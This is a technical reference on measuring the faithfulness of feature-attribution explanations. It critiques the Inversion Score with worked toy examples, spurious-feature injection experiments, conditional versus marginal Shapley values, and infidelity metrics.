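| Explainer | Scores at (1, 1, 1) | R | F | IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact attribution | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 2/3 | 5/9 | 0.57 |
| Constant | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2/3 | 0.24 |
| Output-splitting | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |

The constant explainer easily gets the best score. Its scores never change, so its R is 0, and its F is high because it assigns all the credit to the feature with the largest effect. Leaving undefined correlations out of the average, instead of counting them as zero, would not help the exact attribution. Its R would rise to 1 and its IS to 0.77, while the constant explainer's R would be undefined.

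R is also the same for the exact attribution and the output-splitting explainer, although the measure is meant to separate them. When x1 changes, its output-splitting score changes by a third as much as its exact score. Correlation ignores constant factors, so both explainers get 1 for x1 and for x2. The fixed-output test can separate them because it changes two features at once while keeping the output constant. In this model, changing one feature at a time always changes the output, except for the feature that the model ignores.

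An explainer that returns three random non-negative scores adding up to 1 also does well. Its scores are unrelated to the output, so R is zero apart from sampling error. F averages 1/3, so IS averages 0.47, which is better than the exact attribution's 0.57. A constant explainer that returned (3/2, 0, 0) would do better still. It would have R = 0 and F = 3/2 × 2/3 = 1, so its IS would be zero, the best possible score, even though it credits x1 with more than the whole output and x2 with nothing.

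The plain gradient of this model is (2/3, 1/3, 0), which equals the exact attribution at (1, 1, 1). Yet its IS is 0.31, because the gradient is the same at every input and so has R = 0. Identical attributions for the same input can therefore get different scores, because R depends on what the explainer would have returned for other inputs. Shanklin and colleagues describe a common pattern behind eight criteria for faithfulness: take one explanation of one input, choose altered inputs, assess how the model's output responds to them, and aggregate the results. F fits that pattern, but R also requires a new explanation at every altered input. A loan applicant who has only one explanation could not compute R, even with unlimited access to the lender's model.

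### Two opposite definitions of R

The proof in the paper's appendix uses R = 1 − A instead of R = A, so R is lower for attributions that change with the output than for those that don't. The table also includes the plain gradient and an explainer that always assigns 90% of the output to x1 and 10% to x2.

| Explainer | A | F | IS if R = A | IS if R = 1 − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact attribution | 2/3 | 5/9 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
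| Constant | 0 | 2/3 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Output-splitting | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Plain gradient | 0 | 5/9 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Fixed-share (90% and 10%) | 2/3 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

Among the three original explainers, the appendix definition ranks the right one first and moves the constant explainer from first place to last. Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if they sometimes rank the same two explanations in opposite order. They prove this for three established criteria, and argue that such conflicts usually come from choices that the word "faithfulness" leaves open, so two conflicting criteria can each be right for some purpose. That argument doesn't apply to the two versions of R, because they are supposed to be the same quantity, yet one is high exactly when the other is low.

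The published numbers fit the appendix definition better than the main text's. Tan and colleagues report R = 0 for linear models. In a linear model, an explainer that returns contributions, as SHAP does, gives each feature a score that changes in exact proportion to the output. If every feature has a nonzero weight, A is 1, so R is 1 under the main text's definition and 0 under the appendix's. (An explainer that returned slopes would also get R = 0 under the main text's definition, but only through the convention for undefined correlations.) The random forest result also fits the appendix definition better. If 8.7% is 1 − A, the average correlation was 91.3%, which is plausible for SHAP. With R = A, the same experiment would have produced R = 91.3% and an IS of about 69%, not 24%.

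The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. The conference listing contains only the abstract, which says the framework measures how far explanations "rely on outputs and deviate from faithful input-output relationships". This fits the main text's definition. No released code or published review appears to show which definition the experiments used.

If they did use 1 − A, then R does not measure what it is named for. Suppose the small model had only its first two features, and an explainer gave each of them half the output. The scores would depend only on the output and would change in proportion to it, whichever feature changed. A would be 1 and R would be 0, even though 0 should mean no reliance on the output.

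The fixed-share explainer is fully output-driven, yet its IS is lower than the exact attribution's under both definitions of R (0.54 against 0.57, and 0.35 against 0.39). So choosing the right definition of R would not be enough to fix the score. The fixed-share explainer's advantage comes entirely from F, because A is 2/3 for both.

### Correlation as a merit

Other researchers treat a correlation between attributions and output changes as a good sign. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as such a correlation. They set a group of features to baseline values, record how much the output falls, and add up the group's attributions. They repeat this for many groups of the same size and correlate the sums with the falls in output. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*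 (2026) uses a similar measure, called Faithfulness Estimate, which runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is best.

These measures differ from R in what they compare, not only in sign. Bhatt and colleagues keep the explanation fixed and test whether features with higher scores have larger effects. Tan and colleagues' correlation tracks a single feature's score as the explanation changes. Only a comparison across features can show that an explainer has divided the credit wrongly. In the running example, with groups of one feature, this comparison ranks the explainers in an order that IS fails to produce. The exact attribution gets a correlation of 1, the fixed-share explainer 0.91 and the constant explainer 0.87. The output-splitting explainer gets no value because its three scores are equal.

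A similar correlation is implicit in a procedure for explaining credit refusals. Lenders in the United States must tell a refused applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a form of Shapley values. Their method divides the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among groups of related features, called factors, and lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of reasons, this method ranks the possible lists of reasons in the same order as a correlation does. The correlation is between the fall in the score when some factors are reset to the reference profile and the fraction of the listed reasons that are among those factors.

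In the running example, suppose the reference profile is zero and the notice has room for one reason. There are six ways of resetting one or two of the three features. Across these six, the correlation is 0.87 for a notice naming x1, 0.17 for one naming x2, and −0.52 for one naming x3. A strong correlation here means that the notice names something that really affected the result, so it would be strange to treat it as a sign of rationalisation.

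### What is wrong with F

F supplied most of the published score for the random forest, so its faults matter more than those of R. F has no fixed range. Doubling both weights of the small model changes the exact attribution to (4/3, 2/3, 0) and raises F from 5/9 to 20/9, above the supposed ideal of 1. With R = 1 − A, the exact attribution's IS rises from 0.39 to 0.90. Halving the original weights lowers F to 5/36 but raises IS to 0.65. The explanation is equally correct in all three cases, and only the units of the output differ.

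Explaining a probability does not fix this. Suppose the model's output is min(x1, x2) and the input is (1, 1), so the model returns 1 only if both features are present. Occlusion again gives each feature a score of 1, so F is 2 and (1 − F)² is 1, the same penalty as for F = 0. Rescaling the scores so that their absolute values add up to 1 would keep F between −1 and 1 for a probability, but it would not fix the other faults.

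Negative scores lower F even when they are correct. In the model f(x) = (2x1 − x2)/3, the second feature lowers the output, and the exact attribution at (1, 1, 1) is (2/3, −1/3, 0). Masking x2 changes the output by 1/3 in absolute value, so its term is −1/3 × 1/3, and F is 4/9 − 1/9 = 1/3. An explainer that got the sign wrong and returned (2/3, 1/3, 0) would have F = 5/9. That is a serious mistake for a patient who wants to know whether a reading raised or lowered a predicted risk, yet it increases F. Using the signed change instead of its absolute value would fix the problem, because a negative score would then multiply a negative change. The exact attribution would get 5/9 and the faulty one 1/3.

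F also tends to be higher for explanations that put all the credit on one feature. When the scores are non-negative and add up to 1, F is an average of the output changes, weighted by the scores. A weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the largest value. In the running example that maximum is 2/3, which the constant explainer reaches with (1, 0, 0). The exact attribution reaches only 5/9 because it gives x2 its correct share of the credit. The fixed-share explainer scores higher than the exact attribution for the same reason.

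Shanklin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of criteria, which help explain this preference. The first requires the scores to predict or track how much the output changes. The second requires the output to fall when the features that the explanation picks out are removed. This second kind suits an explanation that only selects features, because how the explanation divides credit among them doesn't affect the result. F evaluates a list of scores mainly by whether it picks out the most influential feature. For the constant explainer, F is the drop in output when x1 is removed.

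A short explanation can be preferable for good reasons. Bhatt and colleagues treat complexity as a separate criterion, measured by the entropy of the features' shares of the total score. Entropy is zero when one feature has all the credit and highest when all features share it equally. In the running example, it is 0 for the constant explainer, 0.64 for the exact attribution and 1.10 for the output-splitting one. Bhatt and colleagues point out that an explanation can involve every feature and still be faithful, although people may find it hard to follow. F combines faithfulness and complexity, so a gain in brevity can make up for a loss of accuracy.

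Some models get a low F whatever the explainer does. Suppose a model averages ten features, all equal to 1, with a baseline of zero. Masking any one of them lowers the output by 1/10, so every list of non-negative scores that adds up to 1 has F = 1/10, including the exact attribution and a list that gives the tenth feature a score of 1. IS cannot fall below 0.64 for any of them. If a model used only one feature, the exact attribution would have F = 1. A difference in IS between two models or two datasets may therefore show only that one model spreads its reliance over more features.

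Redundant features also lower F. For example, a classifier might return 1 if a sentence mentions "apple" or "banana". If a sentence contains both words, masking either one alone doesn't change the output, so F is zero for every possible list of scores. Shapley values would sensibly give each word 1/2, but IS would be at least 0.71. Ordinary text and images are full of such repetition, so an explainer can get a poor score just because the input is redundant.

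### The theorem that should connect the score to the definition

The appendix proof of Theorem 4.5 contradicts Definition 4.1. In the proof, IS rises as the attributions become more sensitive to the input, but under the definition it should fall.

These statements disagree, as the three original explainers show. The size of ∂a/∂x, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 0.75 for the exact attribution, 0.43 for the output-splitting explainer and 0 for the constant one. With R = 1 − A, their IS values are 0.39, 0.53 and 0.75, so the score falls as sensitivity rises. This agrees with the definition and contradicts the proof's conclusion. With R = A, the values are 0.57, 0.67 and 0.24, which fit neither.

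Reversing the direction of the theorem would not make it true in general. The constant lists (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are equally insensitive to the input, but the first has F = 2/3 and the second has F = 0. With R = 1 − A, their scores are 0.75 and 1. Sensitivity to the input alone cannot determine IS, because F depends on whether the credit goes to a feature that matters. A valid theorem would need a further assumption linking F to sensitivity. Without one, a change in IS does not prove that inversion has changed. This affects Tan and colleagues' experiments with spurious features and their proposed remedy, Reproduce-by-Poking, because they judge both by IS.

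### What remains useful

The proposal's question and its two kinds of measurement are still useful, even though its formulas are flawed. Rerunning an explainer on altered inputs can reveal that it does not respond to anything. For methods that report contributions, a low A is a reasonable warning, provided the tester leaves out features that have no effect on the output. It would flag the constant explainer and the random one, but also the plain gradient, which is correctly constant in a linear model. A high A proves little, because output-driven explanations also produce one.

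Masking features is also sound, as long as the tester compares the scores with the output changes instead of multiplying them, as the correlation of Bhatt and colleagues does. Doubling the small model's weights does not affect this correlation, and correct negative scores get full marks. Masking larger groups of features can also deal with redundancy. Suppose the sentence about fruit has a third word that the classifier ignores, and the tester masks two words at a time. The output falls by 1 when both fruit words are masked and by 0 otherwise. The Shapley scores (1/2, 1/2, 0) add up to 1 for the pair of fruit words and to 1/2 for each of the other pairs, so the correlation is 1.

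The correlation is undefined for the model that averages ten features, because every group of a given size has the same effect. It also ignores scale, so it cannot detect scores that are all ten times too large. Bhatt and colleagues add that they sample only some of the possible groups, which can make the estimate inaccurate. Sarpong and Commey, citing Tomsett and colleagues, report that several popular faithfulness metrics agree only weakly, and that the method ranked highest on one metric often comes last on another. They recommend using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. By that standard, R and F are more informative when reported separately, because a combined score doesn't show which of them is responsible for a bad result.

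A correlation measured at one input can still miss an output-driven explainer. For example, an explainer might always assign two thirds of the output to x1 and one third to x2. At (1, 1, 1), it would match the exact attribution and get a correlation of 1. At (0.5, 2, 1), the output is again 1, so it would return the same (2/3, 1/3, 0), but the effects of masking the features are now 1/3, 2/3 and 0, and the correlation drops to 0.5. The exact attribution gets 1 at both inputs. Measuring the correlation at pairs of inputs with the same output therefore combines the masking step with the fixed-output test, and exposes a fault that neither version of the Inversion Score can isolate.

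## Adding a feature that correlates with the output

Tan and colleagues tested for explanatory inversion by planting a false clue. At test time only, they overwrote an irrelevant feature with a value that depends on the output:

x̃ = ψ · f(x) + ε

The constant ψ controls how strongly the new value depends on the output, and ε is normally distributed noise. Tan and colleagues set ψ to 0.8 in their main experiments. Because the model has already been trained, it cannot learn the correlation, so an explainer that is faithful to the model should keep its original explanation. If the explainer shifts importance to the injected feature, Tan and colleagues infer that it is rationalising the output. They measure the effect as the rise in IS.

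In the running example, f(x) = (2x1 + x2)/3 at (1, 1, 1), an injection without noise changes x3 from 1 to 0.8. The model ignores x3, so the output stays at 1 and the exact attribution stays at (2/3, 1/3, 0). An explainer that switched to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) would fail the test. (The small examples in this section, and the recalculations of published scores, are this reference's own.)

### Tables, pictures and sentences

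For the tabular version, Tan and colleagues generated data with six features, only two of which affect the target:

y = x1 · sin(x1) · log(1 + |x2|) + noise

They trained a random forest, a support vector machine (SVM) and a small neural network on these data, then replaced one of the other four features with 0.8y plus noise. The new feature is based on the target y instead of the model's output, but the two are close if the model is accurate.

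A convolutional network learned to tell circles from squares in small greyscale images. The injected feature was a bright pixel in the top-left corner of every image of a square. Tan and colleagues trained TinyBERT, a compact language model, to classify sentences as class 1 if they mentioned "apple" or "banana" and class 0 otherwise. They then inserted an irrelevant word such as "peach" into class 1 sentences with 95% probability.

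IS rose for all 15 combinations of model and explainer. The table shows some of the results, in per cent, before and after the injection.

| Model | Explainer | R | F | IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SHAP | 8.7 → 11.4 | 67.3 → 47.3 | 24.0 → 38.2 |
| SVM | SHAP | 7.5 → 11.8 | 67.2 → 46.4 | 23.8 → 38.8 |
| Neural network (tabular) | SHAP | 8.7 → 12.6 | 64.8 → 41.5 | 25.7 → 42.3 |
| Neural network (tabular) | Integrated Gradients | 9.2 → 12.5 | 62.0 → 38.1 | 27.6 → 44.7 |
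| Neural network (tabular) | Occlusion | 11.1 → 12.1 | 64.2 → 40.7 | 26.5 → 42.8 |
| Image network | SHAP | 17.4 → 32.0 | 36.8 → 17.1 | 46.4 → 62.8 |
| Image network | Occlusion | 21.6 → 29.5 | 39.3 → 22.8 | 45.6 → 58.4 |
| TinyBERT | SHAP | 7.4 → 46.0 | 14.2 → 11.0 | 60.9 → 70.8 |
| TinyBERT | LIME | 3.2 → 5.4 | 18.0 → 17.5 | 58.0 → 58.5 |

When the target was x1 + x2 plus noise, the injection had almost no effect. IS was 0 before and after for linear regression, the SVM and the random forest, and stayed below 2% for the neural network. A perfect score of 0 is odd for the random forest, which can only approximate a sum in steps.

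### What made IS rise

For the random forest, IS would have reached 37.8 even if R had not changed. Almost all of the rise therefore comes from F, which weights the effect of masking each feature by that feature's score. (Tan and colleagues also divide F by the sum of the absolute scores. This makes no difference when the scores add up to 1, but it means the constant explainer (3/2, 0, 0) gets F = 2/3 in the running example, not 1.)

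F can fall because the explainer assigns credit to a feature with little effect. It can also fall because masking the other features changes the output less than before, even if the explainer divides the credit correctly. A rise in IS does not distinguish between these causes. The injected feature's score would be a more direct measure. Tan and colleagues show this score for individual cases, in which the injected feature or the corner pixel gains credit, but their main results report only R, F, IS and a comparison with the features known to be relevant.

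SHAP on text is the exception because its rise in IS comes mostly from R. If R had stayed at 7.4, IS would have reached only 63.2. The jump in R is hard to interpret because the paper defines R in two opposite ways. By the main text's definition, SHAP followed the output more closely after the injection. The appendix's definition fits the published numbers better, and by that definition SHAP followed the output less closely, with the correlation between scores and output falling from about 0.93 to 0.54.

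### A shift can be the right answer

Occlusion and Integrated Gradients explain one input at a time. They run the model only on that input, a baseline and points derived from the two, so they cannot detect that a feature correlates with the output across many inputs.

They also give exactly zero to a feature that the model ignores. Replacing such a feature does not change the output, so its occlusion score is zero, and its gradient is zero all along the path from the baseline. If the neural network had ignored the injected feature, its outputs and occlusion scores would have been the same before and after the feature was added. R and F would have been the same too, apart from chance variation in the nudges used to compute R. But F for occlusion fell from 64.2 to 40.7, so the network must have responded to the injected value, unless the two test sets differed in some other way.

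Tan and colleagues state that the injection does not affect the model's predictions, but they do not report measuring this. Although the injection leaves the trained model unchanged, it can still change the output for a particular input, because a model trained on six features can depend slightly on all six, including those unrelated to the target.

An SVM with a radial-basis kernel, the type used here, depends on every feature by design. It compares the input x with stored training examples s, called support vectors, and adds up terms of the form

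c · exp(−γ‖x − s‖²)

where c is a learned weight, ‖x − s‖ is the distance between the input and the support vector, and γ was 0.1 in this experiment. Every feature contributes to the distance. Suppose a support vector has a value of zero for the irrelevant feature, and the injection moves the input's value from 0 to 2. The squared distance grows by 4, which multiplies the term by exp(−0.4) = 0.67. For a support vector at −1, the factor is exp(−0.8) = 0.45, and for one at 1 the term does not change. The terms change by different amounts, so they will rarely cancel out. An explainer that credits the injected feature is then describing something the model does.

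The same applies to the other models. A random forest usually makes some splits on irrelevant features, because those splits fit noise in the training data. If an image network was trained on single shapes, its training images may never have included an isolated bright pixel in the corner. TinyBERT learned from ordinary text before Tan and colleagues trained it on fruit words, so it may well treat "peach" much like "apple". If it does, masking "apple" alone changes the output less than before, and F falls even for a perfect explanation.

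Two patterns in the results support this reading. On the tabular neural network, IS rose by 16.6 points for SHAP, 16.8 for LIME, 17.1 for Integrated Gradients and 16.3 for occlusion. These methods work very differently, so the similar rises suggest that the cause lies in the model they were all explaining. The results on the linear data also support this reading. The injected feature follows the output there too, so an explainer that rewarded correlation should have been misled again. A linear regression that has learned a weight close to zero for the feature barely responds to it, so an explainer has almost nothing to pick up. Tan and colleagues instead attribute the result to the simplicity of the task.

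The text results fit less well. SHAP and LIME explained the same model, but IS rose by 9.9 points for SHAP and 0.5 for LIME. Any response by the model to "peach" cannot explain that gap by itself, so the explainers must differ in how they handle the extra word.

### Two controls

As a first control, the tester runs the model on each input before and after adding the feature and records the change in output. If no value of the feature that the explainer might try changes the output, the model ignores the feature, and any credit the explainer gives it is an error. If the output does change, some credit is correct, and the tester has to check whether the amount of credit matches the size of the change.

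The second control is to inject values of the same size that do not correlate with the output. The simplest way is to shuffle the injected values among the inputs, which keeps the values themselves and removes the correlation. Suppose a model has learned a faint dependence on x3:

f(x) = (2x1 + x2)/3 + x3/10

The output is 1 at (1, 1, 0) and 3 at (3, 3, 0). The injection sets x3 to 0.8 at the first point and 2.4 at the second. Occlusion then gives x3 scores of 0.08 and 0.24, which average 0.16. Swapping the two injected values also swaps the two scores, so the average is still 0.16. The average score therefore depends on the size of the injected values and not on their correlation with the output.

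When a model's features interact, the shuffled values can produce different output changes, so a tester needs both controls. The explainer is influenced by the correlation only if it assigns the feature more importance after the correlated injection than the output changes can account for. For images and text, the equivalent control is to add the pixel or word equally often to both classes.

Tan and colleagues varied ψ, and IS rose further as ψ increased. They attributed this to stronger correlation, but a larger ψ also makes the injected values larger. If the standard deviation is 1 for the outputs and 0.2 for the noise, doubling ψ from 0.8 to 1.6 raises the correlation only from 0.97 to 0.99 but doubles the part of the injected value that comes from the output. Injecting more features also raised IS, but this likewise increases the number of unusual values in the model's input.

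### Shapley values that reward correlation

Conditional, or observational, Shapley values give a feature credit for correlation alone. They gave the unused x3 a score when it was a copy of x1, because they fill in missing features from cases that match the known ones. Marginal, or interventional, Shapley values fill in missing features without regard to the known ones.

Take the model f(x) = x1, which ignores its second feature. Both features are 0 or 1, each equals 1 half the time, and when x2 is 1 there is a 90% chance that x1 is 1 as well. For the input (1, 1), the expected outputs are:

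| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each feature's Shapley value is the average of its contributions when it comes first and when it comes second. In the conditional version, x2 contributes 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 when first and 1 − 1 = 0 when second, so it gets 0.2. The corresponding contributions of x1 are 0.5 and 0.1, so it gets 0.3. In the marginal version, learning x2 never changes the expected output, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0.

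If p is the chance that x1 is 1 when x2 is 1, the conditional score of x2 is (p − 0.5)/2. The score is zero when the features are unrelated and rises to 1/4 when they always match. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) used the case where they always match to show that a feature can have a nonzero conditional score even though the model does not depend on it.

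The injection test is fair for this kind of explainer. If the explainer estimates expectations from the altered test set, the injected feature is almost enough to predict the output, so the explainer assigns it importance whether or not the model uses it.

Conditional values can even turn into the output-splitting explainer. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, considered what happens when someone computes them directly from a dataset, by averaging the outputs of all examples that share the known values. With continuous measurements, an input's exact values may occur nowhere else. Knowing any single feature then leaves only the input itself. Whichever feature comes first accounts for the whole difference between the output and the average output, and the later ones add nothing. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets an equal share:

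aᵢ = (f(x) − average output) / d

Here d is the number of features. These scores depend only on the output, so this explainer is fully output-driven. Practitioners avoid the problem by averaging over similar examples instead of identical ones, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions then depend on how similar the examples have to be.

They also tried conditional values on a real task, training a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients from ten measurements. The fitted model used only three of them, mainly body mass index and one of the blood tests. The conditional values gave credit to the other seven as well. Baseline Shapley, which sets missing features to fixed baseline values, gave those seven zero.

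### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is right in principle. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the algorithm. People with higher incomes may have larger homes, but typing a higher income into a loan form does not change the home size entered on it. Explaining the algorithm means finding how each entry affects the output, so the other entries should keep their usual distribution when that entry changes. The argument therefore does not depend on how the real characteristics cause one another.

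Janzing and colleagues therefore consider SHAP's shortcut, which treats the features as independent, correct, and they warn against trying to "improve" it by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately. They tested both versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone recordings of people's movements, and the shortcut's marginal values came closer to the right answer. This is not fully independent evidence, because they took the right answer to be each feature's weight multiplied by its difference from the average, which is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model.

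Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from the principle that a feature the model never uses should get no credit. Even if a model obeys a fairness rule against using a feature, conditional values may make it appear to break the rule.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on what the explanation is for. One of them, Scott Lundberg, co-created SHAP. Their first case is a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then changed as many as ten of them to the average, one at a time. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than following the conditional one. An applicant who followed the conditional ranking could waste effort on features that the model does not use.

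In their second case, they wanted to learn about biology. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because the conditional values also gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. This would be useful to a researcher choosing genes for further experiments.

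But Chen and colleagues also got this benefit by changing the model instead of the explainer. When they explained both models with marginal values, an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, recovered more of the true genes than the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours. This weakens the case for using conditional values, even in scientific work.

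Chen and colleagues offer one more use for conditional values, in response to the point about fairness. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index still had nonzero conditional values because it correlates with the features in the model. An auditor could use this to detect a model's reliance on stand-ins for a characteristic it is not supposed to use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins.

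*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) takes a third position and rejects both versions for general use. It argues that Shapley values have mathematical properties people would not expect of an explanation, and that they suit only narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

The dispute has since become less about which version is correct. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. They argue that the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods rest on different principles, and they ask researchers to report the choices they made. For the narrower question of whether an explanation rationalises a model's output, the marginal version is the better choice, and Chen and colleagues recommend it whenever the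 goal is to explain the model.

### When the model does use the spurious feature

A model may rely on a spurious feature, like the hospital tag in the arthritis example, and a faithful explanation then has to highlight it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes between judging an explanation against the features that determine the correct label and judging it against the features that influence the model's prediction. Only the second comparison measures faithfulness.

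Tan and colleagues mix the two when they compare the attributions with the features known to be relevant. For SHAP on the random forest, the cosine similarity between them fell from 88.6% to 83.3% after the injection. DFKI, a German AI research centre, notes in its online catalogue of evaluation metrics that such comparisons assume an accurate model has learned the intended reasons. If the random forest responded to the injected feature, an explanation that correctly showed this would get a lower score.

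A model can also use a feature that does not correlate with its output. Suppose the target is a signal s, and the features are x1 = s + n and x2 = n, where n is unrelated noise. The best model is f(x) = x1 − x2, which removes the noise and returns s exactly. Removing the noise requires x2, even though x2 is uncorrelated with both the target and the output. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. If s and n are both 1, the input is (2, 1) and the exact attribution is (2, −1). A test that required attributions to follow correlation would wrongly count the −1 as a mistake.

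### Whether explanations reveal the reliance

In their 2022 study of planted signals, Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM, an image similarity index, to compare each model's heatmap of a tagged image with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. They did this for models that relied on the tag and for normal models, where a high similarity is a false alarm. With plain gradients on dog photographs, the similarity was 0.71 for the models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal ones. With Integrated Gradients, it was 0.79 and 0.77. Someone looking at these heatmaps could hardly tell which model had the defect.

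Some of the false alarms may be correct descriptions of small effects. Adding the tag could switch a few of a normal model's predictions. It can also change the score without switching the prediction, and a heatmap that shows only relative sizes can make a small effect look large.

In the accompanying user study, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model. Even among people who knew about possible spurious signals, only those who saw TCAV, which measures a model's reliance on named concepts, rejected the defective model. Their median rating was 2, compared with 3 for people who saw heatmaps and 4 for people who saw no explanation.

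In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) included an uncorrelated control of the kind the injection test lacks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

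Clark and colleagues then tested five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, and measured how much of the importance fell on the watermarked area. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had indicated the class during training explained at most 3%. A simple edge filter, which involves no model, gave similar pictures. They conclude that the methods respond mainly to how conspicuous a feature is, and that this may explain earlier reports of heatmaps exposing a watermark.

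The result is a serious problem for anyone who uses heatmaps to find out what a network has learned from its training data, but it is weaker evidence that the heatmaps are unfaithful. The watermark did affect the outputs of networks that had never seen one, since their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on the images with balanced watermarks. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the scores, which could hide the difference between a watermark that counts as evidence for "dog" and one that only obscures the picture. They found that the watermark got less credit when they reversed the brightness scale so that bright pixels had small values. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline, which accounts for part of its emphasis on a bright watermark.

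Heatmaps can contain information that people cannot see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on new networks. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and at least 98% on another, compared with 50% by chance. On the second set, it did about as well on images that lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class, where the heatmaps showed nothing obvious to a person.

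Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the SSIM comparisons of Adebayo and colleagues. They invented a perfect explainer and one that returned pure noise. The perfect explainer scored 1.00 for similarity to the ideal heatmap, and the noise scored 0.97. Their own classifier reached 82% accuracy with the perfect explainer and 51% with the noise.

Their success does not give practitioners a way to find an unknown defect, because the classifier needed examples from networks with and without the same defect. A pattern that only a trained classifier can detect also does not explain the model to a doctor or an engineer, even if it reflects something true about the model.

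Other researchers vary how strongly a model relies on the planted signal and check whether the explanation changes accordingly. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a growing share of the dog pictures in the training data carried a small patch. As the share grew, the model did worse on pictures of ships with the patch added, and more of the most highlighted pixels in those pictures fell inside the patch. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses the same approach to test explanations based on concepts. As a model comes to depend on an injected cue, its accuracy on images without the cue falls, and the explanation should give less credit to real concepts. For the paper's own method, the correlation between accuracy and this credit was 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another. None of three variants of a competing method tracked the change reliably on both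 datasets. Both papers tested methods they were introducing, but varying the model's reliance makes a test harder to pass by highlighting whatever stands out, because the cue looks the same however much the model relies on it.

All these tests depend on knowing whether the model uses the feature, which a tester can establish without an explainer. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) starts with cases where a cue points to the wrong label. Suppose the word "brilliant" usually appears in positive reviews, and a model wrongly labels as positive 60 of 200 negative reviews containing the word (30%), but only 40 of 400 without it (10%). A two-proportion test gives z = 6.2, a far larger difference than chance would produce. The reviews with "brilliant" might be milder in other ways, so *UNMASK* uses this comparison only to select cues, then alters texts to check whether the cue itself changes the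 prediction.

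## How infidelity, sensitivity and stability tests differ

Researchers were altering inputs to check explanations years before anyone proposed the Inversion Score (IS). Infidelity, completeness and deletion tests compare an explanation with changes in the model's output. Sensitivity and stability tests measure how much the explanation itself changes. Tan and colleagues argue that IS captures a fault that all of these tests miss, and the running example, f(x) = (2x1 + x2)/3 at (1, 1, 1), is small enough to check that claim. (The calculations on small models in this section are this reference's own.)

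### Infidelity and completeness

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity as

INFD = E[ ( I · a − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ]

Here I is a change that the tester subtracts from the input, and E is the average over the tester's chosen distribution of changes. The product I · a is the fall in output that the attributions a predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the model's response to a changed input, and 0 is the best result. The formula treats attributions as slopes, so if an explainer reports contributions relative to a baseline, the tester first divides each one by the feature's distance from the baseline. In the running example every distance is 1, so the division leaves the attributions unchanged.

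Suppose the tester removes one feature at a time, each equally often. The output falls by 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The exact attribution predicts these falls, so its infidelity is 0. The constant explainer predicts falls of 1, 0 and 0. It is wrong by 1/3 for x1 and for x2, so its infidelity is (1/9 + 1/9 + 0)/3 = 2/27, or about 0.074. The output-splitting explainer predicts 1/3 each time, which is wrong by 1/3 for every feature except x2, so its infidelity is also 2/27. The fixed-share explainer, which gives 90% of the output to x1 and 10% to x2, had a better IS than the exact attribution, but its infidelity is 0.036, which correctly ranks it behind the exact attribution.

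These results depend on which changes the tester makes. Removing all three features at once turns the test into the completeness check. The scores then only have to predict the total fall, and all three explainers get an infidelity of 0. Yeh and colleagues prove that removing single features makes occlusion the best possible explanation, very small changes to single features make the gradient the best, and a particular weighting of groups of features makes Shapley values the best.

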